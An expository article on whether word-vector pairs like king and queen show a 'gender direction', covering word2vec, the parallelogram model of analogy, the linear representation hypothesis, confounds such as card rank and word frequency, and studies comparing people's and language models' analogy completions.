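# Word pairs such as king and queen as evidence for concept directions

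## Word vectors, word pairs and concept directions

A word vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that a computer program uses to represent a word. The list typically has between 50 and 1,000 numbers, which serve as coordinates, so each word is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Programs that learn their vectors from text put words with similar meanings close together. In 2013 researchers reported that the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king" roughly equals "woman" minus "man". Many people have since taken this shared difference to be the direction that represents gender. But "king" and "queen" also differ in other ways, and subtracting their vectors does not show which differences in meaning the result reflects.

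### Vectors from neighbouring words

Word vectors are based on an idea from the 1950s, when the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. This claim is now called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word might read that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice. If they have seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, they will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

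The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count how often a word appears within a few words of chosen context words. For the context words "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin use counts from Wikipedia to give small word vectors: (442, 8, 2) for "cherry", (5, 1683, 1670) for "digital" and (5, 3982, 3325) for "information".

To compare two such vectors, researchers mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

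cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The dot product v · w multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The length of v, written |v|, is the square root of v · v. Frequent words have large counts, so without dividing by the lengths they would look similar to everything. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. "Information" has a cosine of 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

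Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, replaced counting with prediction, and their methods became the software package word2vec. Its best-known method, skip-gram, goes through a text and adjusts each word's vector until it is good at predicting the words nearby. In the common version of the training, every word starts with random numbers. When the program reaches "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it changes the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" so that their dot product rises. It also draws a few random words, "aardvark" for instance, and lowers their dot products with "apricot". The quantity it is fitting is the probability that a word c really is a neighbour of the word w:

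P(c is a neighbour of w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · w))

Each word has two vectors in this scheme, one for when it is the middle word and one for when it is a neighbour. Users usually keep the first or add the two.

No one gives the program a definition of gender or marks "king" and "queen" as a pair, so any regularity in the vectors comes from the text and the training procedure. The program gives each spelling a single vector, regardless of what the word means in a given sentence. For example, "queen" has the same vector whether it refers to a monarch or a chess piece.

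### Difference vectors and the parallelogram

Subtracting one word's vector from another's, entry by entry, gives a difference vector, which papers also call an offset. It is the arrow from the first word's point to the second's. Cosine similarity can compare two words or two arrows. The cosine between "king" and "queen" measures how alike the words are. A claim about gender depends instead on the cosine between (queen − king) and (woman − man), which measures how nearly parallel the two arrows are.

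If the arrow from a to b equals the arrow from c to d, the four points are the corners of a parallelogram. Given three corners one can compute the last:

d = c + b − a

With "man" as a, "woman" as b and "king" as c, this gives king − man + woman, and the hope is that the result is near "queen". The same equation has a second, less often mentioned reading. If queen − king equals woman − man, then queen − woman equals king − man. The differences in the first equation would represent gender and those in the second royalty, and the arithmetic doesn't favour either reading.

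The parallelogram comes from psychology. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed that people hold concepts in memory as points in a space and solve "a is to b as c is to what?" by looking for the concept nearest to c + b − a. They illustrated this with eight kinship terms at the corners of a cube. Son is at (0, 0, 0), daughter at (0, 0, 1), uncle at (1, 1, 0) and aunt at (1, 1, 1). Daughter minus son is (0, 0, 1), and adding that to uncle gives aunt. The difference between son and daughter represents only sex because Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed the words by hand.

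Rumelhart and Abrahamson used ratings collected by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate how different 30 common mammals were from one another. A scaling program had fitted the ratings into a space with three dimensions, roughly size, ferocity and humanness. They drew animals at random to make 30 analogy problems, such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?", each with four possible answers at increasing distances from the computed point. Thirty-five students ranked the answers. The nearest animal received 70.9% of the first choices, and the farthest received fewer than 5%. In a later experiment, they taught students three invented animals purely through analogies. The students then rated how much these animals differed from real mammals, and their ratings correlated at 0.90 to 0.95 with distances in the space. The geometry predicted people's choices well for this small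 set of animals. Half a century later, *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with answers from people and from six language models.

### The demonstration of 2013

*Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) made the king and queen example famous. The paper used vectors from the input layer of a recurrent neural network, not from word2vec. A recurrent network is an older kind of language model that reads a sentence one word at a time, and this one was trained on 320 million words of broadcast news. To answer the question "a is to b as c is to what?", the researchers scaled all vectors to length 1, computed b − a + c and picked the word whose vector had the highest cosine with the result. King − man + woman gave a vector very close to "queen".

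The main test set in that paper had 8,000 questions about grammatical forms, such as good and better, year and years, and see and saw. The best vectors gave correct answers to 39.6% of them, compared with a small fraction of one percent for guessing. None of those questions concerned gender. The paper's evidence on gender was the king and queen calculation and a drawing of three word pairs with matching arrows.

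The word2vec paper by Mikolov and colleagues, which circulated in January 2013 and already quoted the queen result, introduced a test of 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar. One of its 14 categories covered man–woman pairs, with items such as "brother is to sister as grandson is to granddaughter". An answer counted only if it exactly matched the expected word, but the search excluded the three words in the question, which affects the results considerably. In a comparison of methods trained on the same data, skip-gram answered 55% of the meaning questions correctly. Those questions also cover capital cities, currencies and American states, so the figure is weak evidence about gender in particular. Later that year, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) added the other standard example, Madrid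 − Spain + France, whose nearest word is "Paris".

The parallelograms found in 2013 were new because they came from a program trained only on running text, which placed family words and capital cities in roughly parallel arrangements. Rumelhart and Abrahamson had written one of their spaces by hand and taken the other from people's ratings.

### How a language model uses vectors

A word-embedding program such as word2vec produces a table of word vectors as its final output. A large language model uses its vectors to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. This requires a vector for the context as well as one for each token.

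Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the vector that the model computes from the whole context x, and γ(y) for the vector by which it scores a candidate next word y. The second is the output vector; papers call it the unembedding vector. The score of a word is the dot product of the two, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

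P(y | x) = exp(λ(x) · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x) · γ(w))

The sum in the denominator runs over every word w in the vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In an example from the *Transformers* chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the context is "Thanks for all the", and a well-trained model's context vector should have a large dot product with the output vector for "fish". Many models use the same table of vectors to represent input words and to score output words, which is called weight tying. Others learn two separate tables.

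The context vector changes with every sentence. The output vector for "queen" stays the same whether the text is about monarchs, cards or bees.

The formula gives the difference vector a definite role. Divide the probability of "queen" by the probability of "king" in the same context. The denominators are identical and cancel, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

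So the difference between the two output vectors, multiplied by the context vector, determines the odds of one word against the other. This relationship is exact and holds for any two words. The difference need not represent gender, because the same fixed vector has to give the right odds in every context where one word is more likely than the other, including sentences about a woman on a throne and the strongest piece in chess.

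Researchers can now look for a gender direction in the table of input vectors, the table of output vectors, the context vector, or the intermediate vectors that the model computes on the way to the context vector. The 2013 network's parallelograms were in the input table. A finding about one of these places may not hold for another. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that researchers often use mathematical results about the softmax, which cover only the last layer, to justify claims about earlier layers.

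### Three things "gender is a direction" can mean

The general claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Park and colleagues pointed out that people use the term for at least three different claims.

The oldest is about parallel differences. Take every pair of words that differ in gender, subtract the male word from the female one, and all the arrows should lie along one line:

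v(female word) − v(male word) = α g

Here g is the gender direction and α is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair, so the arrows can differ in length but must point the same way. An arrow from queen to king would point along −g. Park and colleagues call this the subspace meaning, and it is the claim that the king and queen example illustrates.

Another claim is that a concept can be measured from a model's context vector. After the model reads a text about a person, for example, multiplying each number in the vector by a fixed weight and adding the products should indicate whether that person is male or female. Researchers find the weights by fitting them to labelled examples, and they call the result a linear probe. A probe can succeed partly by detecting something other than the intended concept. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in the training examples were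 mostly about men, the probe could detect French as well as maleness. A probe can also fail because the researcher described the concept badly. Lee and colleagues describe work on a network trained on records of the board game Othello, where probes for "black or white piece" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%.

The last claim is that adding a multiple of g to the model's internal vector, an intervention often called steering, should switch the output from male to female and leave everything else unchanged. Leaving everything else unchanged is the harder requirement. A vector that turns "king" into "queen" but also makes the text more French, or more concerned with chess, does not meet it.

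None of the three meanings follows from another without further assumptions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) makes a related distinction between features that a model stores linearly and features that a linear method can read back out. Park and colleagues prove connections among the three meanings, but their proofs start from counterfactual pairs, which differ only in the target concept. King and queen are one of their examples.

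Even "gender" needs a precise definition. Lee and colleagues observe that one group of researchers studied it by turning masculine nouns into feminine ones, while another studied gender bias in sentences that begin "I asked the nurse a question". Both groups refer to gender and to directions, but there is no particular reason to expect the two methods to give the same vector.

### The inference, step by step

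With the terms in place, the reasoning that leads from a word pair to a concept direction looks like this:

1. "King" and "queen" differ in gender.
2. Their difference vector therefore carries gender.
3. Other gender pairs, such as "man" and "woman", have the same difference vector.
4. So the model represents gender as a direction.

The opening premise, that the two words differ in gender, is true but too weak for the argument, because they may also differ in other ways. The word "carries" leaves the same gap. If the vectors reflect gender at all, their difference will contain some of it, but it may also contain any amount of other material. Comparing other pairs partly closes the gap. "Man" and "woman" are not chess pieces, so if their difference really matches queen − king, chess cannot account for much of either difference. But the comparison cannot rule out a property that goes along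 with gender in both pairs. The conclusion also uses the phrase "as a direction" without specifying whether it refers to parallel differences, measurement or intervention, and the premises concern only parallel differences.

The evidence gathered since 2013 bears on different steps. Studies of how people interpret the two words address what the pair stands for. Researchers check the match with other pairs by using analogy scores and by measuring directly how parallel the arrows are. Mathematical theory and experiments with altered training text address why such a match would arise and whether it requires a shared concept. Replacing one list of pairs with another tests how much the direction depends on the researcher's choice of words. Testing the claim that a vector changes gender alone requires adding it to a running model and checking what else changes.

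## What the pair king and queen could stand for

"King" and "queen" differ in gender when they refer to monarchs, but both words have many other uses, and a program that learns word vectors from running text is trained on all of them. WordNet is a database that sorts English words by meaning, and the HyperDic entries drawn from it list ten senses for *king* and twelve for *queen*. These entries don't show how often each sense occurs in a training text, so they can only suggest what might be in the vectors.

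### Monarchs, cards, chess pieces and names

King and queen differ in gender when they mean "a male sovereign" and "a female sovereign ruler", which HyperDic lists as opposites. The same is true for termites, since Dictionary.com's entry for *king* includes the fertile male termite, and the queen is the colony's fertile female. Bees don't fit this reading because the queen bee's mate is called a drone, not a king.

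Many queens never ruled, however. *Queen* also means the wife or widow of a king, and Merriam-Webster lists that sense first. HyperDic lists four women as examples of queens who ruled, including Cleopatra and Mary Queen of Scots, and ten as queens by marriage, including Anne Boleyn, Marie Antoinette and Nefertiti. It lists more than seventy kings but has no sense for a king by marriage. Open English Wordnet, a newer version of the database, includes the sense "the husband or widower of a queen". Even in the ruling sense, HyperDic classes *king* under sovereigns and *queen* under female aristocrats. When a text mentions a king and his queen, it often contrasts a ruler with a ruler's spouse, so the difference between the two word vectors could reflect political power as well as gender.

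In a pack of cards the queen ranks above the jack and below the king, according to the American Heritage definition on Wordnik. In chess the order depends on whether the pieces are ranked by importance or by power. HyperDic describes the king as "the weakest but the most important piece" and the queen as the most powerful. The king moves one square at a time, while the queen can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line. Draughts has kings but no queens. "Queen" is also a chess verb meaning to promote a pawn, while HyperDic lists no verb sense for "king".

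Both words are also used as names. WordNet's senses of "King" include Martin Luther King, the guitarist B. B. King and the tennis player Billie Jean King, a woman. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, point out that the existence of the band Queen is enough to make the king–queen difference unequal to the man–woman difference in a model with one vector per word. How much names matter depends on how the program treats capital letters. If it converts its text to lower case, the surname and the word for a monarch share a vector. Llama 2, the language model that Park and colleagues studied, has separate vectors for "king" and "King", so the surname should mostly affect the vector for "King".

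A less obvious difference is that "king" is the more common word in most English text. Park and colleagues treated frequency as a concept, even though it isn't part of a word's meaning. They took 32 pairs of common and less common synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible", and found that the difference vectors lined up with one another better than those of random word pairs did. Word frequency could therefore plausibly account for part of the king–queen difference.

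HyperDic lists "king" and "queen" as synonyms in one sense, that of a competitor who holds a leading position. Open English Wordnet has since narrowed that sense of "king" to male competitors.

### What subtraction removes

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the vector for each word is a sum of parts:

v(king) = royal + male + k

v(queen) = royal + female + q

Here k and q stand for everything else about the two words. Subtracting gives

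v(queen) − v(king) = (female − male) + (q − k)

The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" leaves out royalty if both words have it in equal amounts, even though it may be the most important thing about them. The same goes for other properties they share, such as being nouns, chess pieces and picture cards. The difference includes gender, but also the position of ruler or spouse, the order of the cards, mobility on the chessboard and word frequency, to whatever extent the vectors reflect them. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (2016) criticises the analogy test for assuming that "king" and "queen" differ only in gender and ignoring the other properties.

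To look for a royalty direction one needs a pair that contrasts in royalty, such as "man" and "king". Now the male part cancels:

v(king) − v(man) = royal + (k − m)

where m is everything else about "man". This pair has confounds of its own, and probably more of them. Kings differ from most men in power and wealth, and they turn up in texts about earlier centuries. "King" is a card and a surname, and it can mean a business magnate. Adding the pair "woman" and "queen" would help with some of these, since few people have the surname Queen, but both royal words are still playing cards and neither of the ordinary ones is.

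A difference also has a sign, which makes it awkward to name. Rogers and colleagues ask in a footnote whether man minus woman is femaleness, maleness or some "gender change" feature. The subtraction gives a change from one word to another, which is not the same as a property of either word. Park and colleagues handle this by fixing an order for every concept, such as male ⇒ female.

### A pair belongs to a concept only within a list

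Park and colleagues specify a concept by listing its counterfactual pairs. For male ⇒ female, they list (man, woman), (king, queen) and an ellipsis. Readers can continue the list with pairs such as (uncle, aunt) because the first pair makes the intention clear. If the list had started with (ace, king), the natural pair after (king, queen) would be (queen, jack).

| Other pairs on the list | What changes when "king" becomes "queen" |
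|---|---|
| man, woman; uncle, aunt | male to female |
| ace, king; queen, jack | one card down, in games where the ace is high |
| bishop, queen; rook, queen | weaker to stronger chess piece |
| bad, terrible | more common to less common word |

The pair "king" and "queen" belongs on each of these lists, and its difference vector is the same every time. Asking which concept the pair exemplifies makes no sense until someone supplies the other examples or states the concept in words.

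Family words have the same problem. Newman-Griffis, Lai and Fosler-Lussier (2017), in *Insights into Analogy Completion from the Biomedical Domain*, examine "brother is to sister as husband is to wife", a question from the word2vec test set. The second word of each pair is the female counterpart of the first, but a brother and sister are siblings, while a husband and wife are married. Anyone who compares the two difference vectors must assume either that both pairs have all the same relations, which is false here, or that the female-counterpart relation outweighs the rest. Newman-Griffis and colleagues call this the Same-Relationship assumption. A king and queen are often married too, so close agreement between their pair and "husband" and "wife" would be weaker evidence for a gender direction than agreement with "brother" and "sister".

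Another complaint is that a relation can be too loose to be informative. In one existing test set, the answer to "apricot is to stone as trumpet is to what?" is "mouthpiece". A stone is part of an apricot and a mouthpiece is part of a trumpet, but a trumpet's valves and slide are parts of it too. A researcher can list many pairs under "part of" that have little in common.

Adding pairs to a list rules out some readings, but not a property that varies with gender in every pair. Word frequency may be such a property. The male word is more common in "man" and "woman", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress", so these pairs fit a difference in frequency as well as they fit a difference in gender. Separating the two would require adding pairs in which the female word is at least as common as the male word.

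Rogers and colleagues connect this difficulty to an old point in philosophy, that analogy can suggest hypotheses but is not a rule of inference. Earth and Mars both orbit the Sun, have at least one moon and turn on an axis. Earth supports life, so perhaps Mars does too, but the similarities don't guarantee it. They add that any word can have hundreds of linguistic relations. When two pairs of words have similar differences, a common concept is a reasonable guess, but finding out which of the many relations is responsible takes further work.

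### An example with known coordinates

An invented example shows what the difference between two words contains. Each word has three coordinates: how female it is, how royal it is, and its card rank, which is 0 for words that are not cards.

| Word | Female | Royal | Card rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| queen | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| jack | −1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| man | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 0 | 0 |

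Going from king to queen gives (2, 0, −0.4), and going from man to woman gives (2, 0, 0). The lengths are about 2.04 and 2, so the cosine between the two differences is

4 / (2.04 × 2) ≈ 0.98

The arrows are very nearly parallel, but the king–queen difference still includes the full step in card rank between the two cards. The high cosine shows only that this step is small compared with the change in gender.

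Researchers commonly estimate a concept direction by averaging the differences across a list of word pairs. Averaging king to queen with man to woman gives (2, 0, −0.2), which is mostly gender with a little card rank. The step from queen to jack is (−2, −0.5, −0.4), and averaging king to queen with that step instead gives (0, −0.25, −0.4). Gender cancels because one step goes from male to female and the other goes back, leaving mainly a fall in card rank and some loss of royalty. The vectors for "king" and "queen" are the same in both calculations, so the difference in the result comes entirely from the other pair.

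In the second calculation, the steps have lengths of 2.04 and 2.1, but their average has a length of only 0.47, and the cosine between the two steps is −0.90. Checking whether the steps are parallel would reveal a problem with the list, even though every pair on it is correct. Pairs can therefore share a real concept even when their steps point in nearly opposite directions, if some larger difference outweighs it.

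Parallel arrows don't guarantee that the direction stands for gender alone, either. Adding nine pairs like man and woman, which have no card rank, shrinks the leftover rank in the average from −0.4 to −0.04. Averaging works well against a confound that affects one pair, but it doesn't reduce one that affects every pair equally. If a fourth coordinate stood for frequency and fell by 0.3 in every pair, it would also fall by 0.3 in the average, however many pairs the list had. The arrows would all be parallel, and their direction would be a fixed mixture of gender and frequency.

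The royalty pair also fails to isolate its concept in this space. King minus man is (0, 1, 0.6), which has no gender component but combines royalty with a good deal of card rank. Queen minus woman is (0, 1, 0.2), so using both pairs reduces the card component without removing it.

These figures depend on the invented coordinates. If the card ranks were five times as large, as they might be for a program trained on books about bridge and poker, king to queen would be (2, 0, −2) and its cosine with man to woman would drop to 0.71. Theoretical work sometimes uses simpler coordinates. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) gives "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" two attributes, royalty and gender, each with the value −1 or 1, so queen minus king is purely a difference in gender. That is a sensible way to study how parallelograms arise, but it assumes that the words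 differ only in these two attributes.

The same paper describes a case where the equation holds even though the vectors don't encode gender. When the vectors have too few dimensions, they encode only the royalty attribute, so "king" and "queen" have the same vector, as do "man" and "woman". Queen minus king then equals woman minus man because both differences are zero.

In a real model, the coordinates have no labels such as "female" or "card rank". Each word vector in the Llama 2 model that Park and colleagues used is a list of 4,096 numbers, and training doesn't even fix the axes. Park and colleagues show that applying an invertible linear transformation to all the output vectors, and a compensating one to the context vectors, leaves the probability of every next word unchanged. A researcher who measures a cosine of 0.98 between two difference vectors therefore cannot look up what causes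 the remaining discrepancy. It might be card rank, word frequency or noise from training.

A suitable set of labels may not exist. Rogers and colleagues warn against reading word arithmetic as adding and subtracting features of meaning. Linguists tried to break word meanings into such features decades ago, but the features were hard to define, applied to only part of the vocabulary, and forced meanings into either-or oppositions that don't match how people think. The three columns in the table above help expose a mistake in reasoning, but they are not a theory of what "queen" means.

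### Ambiguous words, ambiguous pairs and vague concepts

People often describe all of these difficulties as ambiguity, but there are different kinds, and they call for different remedies.

One kind of ambiguity arises when a single word has several senses. "King" can mean a monarch or a card, and the sentence usually makes clear which. *On Ambiguity* (2026) calls this flexible ambiguity, because the reader picks the meaning that suits the context. A word-embedding program cannot choose a meaning this way, and its single vector for "king" mixes the senses in proportions that depend on the training text. Splitting words into tokens creates further accidental senses. Park and colleagues mention the French word "bas", meaning "down", which is also the first token of English words such as "basalt" and "basil". It helps to choose words with fewer senses, or to use a language model's internal vectors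 for the word in a particular sentence.

Even when the sense of each word in a pair is clear, the relation between the words may not be. In a sentence plainly about a reigning king and his wife, rather than cards or chess pieces, the two people still differ both in gender and in who rules. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* gives the example of London, which is both the political and the cultural capital of England, so the pair could stand for either relation. In Turkey, by contrast, the cultural capital is Istanbul and not Ankara. Liu and colleagues note that "diary" and "person" can be related as a text and its author or as a text and its subject.

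The same problem arises with whole texts. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) concerns steering vectors, which researchers often compute by averaging a model's internal vectors over one set of prompts and subtracting the average over another. The two sets are meant to differ in a single concept, but they may also differ in length, syntax or answer format, and the resulting vector can reflect any of these differences. Researchers can address this by finding other pairs or, better, by using every combination of the properties so that each varies independently of the rest.

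Even a perfect set of pairs would leave it unclear which concept the pairs stand for, because "gender" has several meanings and people draw the boundaries between them differently. One meaning is grammatical. In Spanish, for example, the chess queen is called "dama" or "reina", both feminine nouns, although the piece has no sex. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* describes an experiment with an artificial language in which "feminine" and "masculine" were only patterns of agreement between words. The learned vectors encoded the distinction reliably, although the words did not refer to anything.

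Gender can also mean biological sex or gender identity. *On Ambiguity* argues that "man" and "woman" are rigidly ambiguous between these two. People within one community treat the words as having a single clear meaning, while another community uses them for a different concept. More context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because each community applies its own meaning in every setting. Researchers usually treat "man" and "woman" as the clear case and check "king" and "queen" against it, so the ambiguity also affects their standard of comparison.

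Stereotypes are another complication. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) starts from the match between man minus woman and king minus queen, then reports that the same embeddings contain sexist associations, such as the one in its title. "Homemaker" is not the female form of "computer programmer" the way "queen" is the female form of "king". A gender direction should include such associations if it is used to measure bias in a model, but not if it is used to change "he" to "she" in a story without changing the character's job.

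Some of the disagreement would go away if researchers said exactly what they were looking for. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim about linear representation should name the model, the place in the model, the data, and a rule that assigns a label to each input. A researcher writing such a rule for gender would have to decide how to label HyperDic's example "the queen of ocean liners".

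## How people and language models complete ambiguous analogies

*Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020), a study of how people complete analogies, used "king is to queen as prince is to what?" to check that participants were paying attention. The problem is easy because the word "prince" shows which relation is meant. King and queen are also both playing cards, but a pack has no prince, whereas a prince does have a female counterpart. Other problems make the intended relation less clear, and people's answers to them show how far a word pair determines a relation.

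### Similarity rules and the parallelogram

Peterson and colleagues collected about 30 answers to each of more than 800 problems. On average, 47 to 55% of people gave the most common answer, depending on the problem set. For individual problems, the share ranged from 6 to 100%.

The researchers then tested which rule best predicted the answers, using vectors from word2vec and from GloVe, a program that fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. For "a is to b as c is to what?", the parallelogram rule ranks every word in the vocabulary by its closeness to c + b − a. A simpler rule ranks words by their closeness to c and ignores a and b. Where the two rules ranked a human answer differently, the simpler rule ranked it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe. The two rules did about equally well on the most popular answers, but the simpler rule fit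 the full range of answers better.

Completed analogies are weak evidence of how people understood the first pair. Liu and colleagues point out that "queen" is a good answer to "man is to woman as king is to what?" both because it is the female counterpart of "king" and because it is close to "king" in meaning, since both are royal. Someone who ignored "man" and "woman" could still answer "queen".

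### Pairs with more than one relation

To get around this problem, Peterson and colleagues also showed people two complete pairs and asked how similar the relations were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The cosine between the two difference vectors predicted these ratings well for some relations, such as "farmer" to "tractor", but failed for synonyms and for opposites such as "old" and "young".

The order of the pairs also affected people's ratings. People who saw "angry : smile" before "exhausted : run" rated the match 4.76 on average, and those who saw the pairs in reverse rated it 2.36. The researchers suggest that the first group thought of things an angry or exhausted person doesn't want to do. People who started from "exhausted : run" may have thought that running causes exhaustion, but smiling doesn't cause anger. Of 500 comparisons, 75 showed a statistically significant effect of order, where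 chance alone would produce about 25. Cosine similarity is the same whichever pair comes first, so it cannot reproduce this effect.

A further experiment used sets of three pairs, including "nurse : patient", "mother : baby" and "frog : tadpole". Sixty people rated the analogies between them from 1 to 7:

| Analogy | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| nurse : patient and mother : baby | 5.55 |
| mother : baby and frog : tadpole | 6.35 |
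| nurse : patient and frog : tadpole | 2.45 |

A mother looks after her baby as a nurse looks after a patient, and she is the adult of its species as a frog is of a tadpole's. If each pair had one fixed relation, represented by one point in a space, these ratings would be very hard to explain. Distances between three points x, y and z obey the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Psychologists often assume that perceived similarity s falls off with distance as s = exp(−d). Substituting this turns the inequality into

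s(x, z) ≥ s(x, y) · s(y, z)

Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three ratings are 0.76, 0.89 and 0.24. The product of the first two is 0.68, so the similarity between the nurse and frog pairs should be at least 0.68, but it is only 0.24. Nine of the twelve sets broke the inequality by a statistically reliable margin. The experiment shows that no single fixed arrow from "mother" to "baby" can represent everything people take the pair to mean. It doesn't show how common such pairs are, because the researchers chose the sets to break the inequality. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether a parallelogram could still work with word vectors that change with the context.

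### Answers from six language models

Liu and colleagues gave 846 of the same problems to six language models to investigate whether the parallelogram did badly because it is a poor model of analogy or because people are poor at producing analogies. Each model answered every problem 40 times, ten times for each of four wordings, for a total of 203,040 answers. The earlier study had collected 26,265 answers from people. The human answers were more varied, with 9,136 distinct completions compared with 5,943 from the models.

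The researchers recruited 390 people to rate the completed analogies, again on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives each model's average rating minus the human average.

| Model | All answers | Most frequent answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +0.18 | no significant difference |
| o4-mini | +0.17 | no significant difference |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.15 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.13 | no significant difference |
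| Gemma-3-27B | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.006 (not significant) | −0.10 |

Even the largest gap is under a fifth of a point. It disappears when only the most frequent answer to each problem counts, so most of it comes from the less frequent, weaker answers that people gave. The most frequent answers made up 64% of people's answers and 85% of the models'. A sampling setting that discarded unlikely words caused some of the models' consistency.

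Raters scored 1,869 completions that the models produced but nobody in the human sample did, and they preferred 217 of these to the best human answer. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", they scored the models' answer, "shock", at 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", at 5.62.

Similarity to the third word again accounted for the whole range of answers better than the parallelogram did, for both models and people, but it did not explain which answers raters liked. The models' advantage on a problem tended to be larger when their answers made the two GloVe difference vectors more nearly parallel, and when they used rarer words. When their answers were closer to the third word, the advantage was, if anything, smaller. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people consider a good analogy better than it describes how they come up with one. But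 the relationship is weak for individual answers. The cosine between the difference vectors had a correlation of 0.19 with the ratings, which accounts for less than 4% of their variation.

The researchers also altered the GloVe vectors to make parallelograms more exact. They grouped 4,422 word pairs by relation and combined pairs within each group into 123,454 analogies. They left out every pair that appeared in the human or model answers, then fitted one transformation of the whole space that brought c + b − a closer to d across these analogies. After this change, the parallelogram method's top-ranked word matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of model answers, up from 6.3%. The method's correlation with the ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

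So the parallelogram's poor performance is partly due to the GloVe vectors. But the fitting procedure used labels for which pairs shared a relation. The improvement therefore shows that a space can accommodate many labelled relations at once, but it doesn't show which relation an unlabelled pair like "king" and "queen" represents.

### Diary and person

One of the 846 problems was "diary is to person as biography is to what?". People answered "author" and the models answered "subject". A diary's author is usually also its subject, but a biography is usually about someone other than its author, so the first pair gives no reason to prefer either answer.

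Raters preferred "author" in this case. Liu and colleagues think this is because authorship comes to mind first, and they consider "subject" equally legitimate. For "backdrop is to vista as documentary is to what?", raters instead preferred the models' answer, "reality", which is what a documentary represents. It scored 5.6, while people's answers, "story" and "film", scored 5.0 and 3.8. Across all the problems about representations, neither the human nor the model answers had a significant advantage.

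Raters have to choose a reading of an ambiguous pair before they can judge an answer, so their ratings cannot settle which reading is correct. For example, given "Elizabeth is to queen as Ireland is to what?", raters favoured "country" over "republic", although Liu and colleagues consider "republic" arguably more precise. "Queen" can mean the kind of thing Elizabeth was or the particular office she held.

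### Examples that fit two rules

Analogy problems make it hard to tell which interpretation someone chose, because the answer may depend more on the third word than on the first pair. Researchers get clearer results by writing examples that fit two known rules and then testing a case where the rules give different answers. In a simple letter puzzle, "abc" becomes "abd", and the solver has to say what "lmn" becomes. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) explain in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* that the intended answer is "lmo", found by moving the last letter one step along the alphabet. The answer "lmd" is also valid, under the rule that the last letter becomes d.

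In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave ambiguous examples to two versions of GPT-3, the base model and one that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. In one set-up, every example labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every example labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could depend on the opinion or on the topic. The researchers showed each model 16 examples and tested it on cases such as favourable restaurant reviews. Both models generally labelled the reviews by opinion rather than topic.

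The two models behaved differently on another task, where the labels in the examples fit two rules, one based on whether one sentence followed from another and one based on whether the text was a government document or fiction. On test items where the two rules gave different labels, the base model followed the type of text 87.9% of the time and the instruction-trained model 28.7%. The examples fit both rules equally well, so the difference must come from the models' training.

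Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and language models the same kind of problem. Each sentence, such as "The duck is in the canyon", had two features that could determine its label, here an animal and an outdoor location. After two examples and no useful instruction, people and many of the models were right about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. However, people got every answer right when the intended rule was whether the sentence contained "not". The researchers suggest that negation may stand out to people but not to models. With up to 20 examples, the best model identified the intended rule more reliably than the participants did.

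Extra examples help only if they separate the rules. Suppose a reader is deciding between rules A and B. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after N independent examples satisfy

log [P(A | examples) / P(B | examples)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σ log [p(example | A) / p(example | B)]

Each example that is equally likely under both rules adds zero to the sum, so if all the examples are like that, the reader's odds don't change. For instance, if the female word is the less common one in every gender pair, the reader can't tell from any number of pairs whether the rule is a change of gender or a change of frequency.

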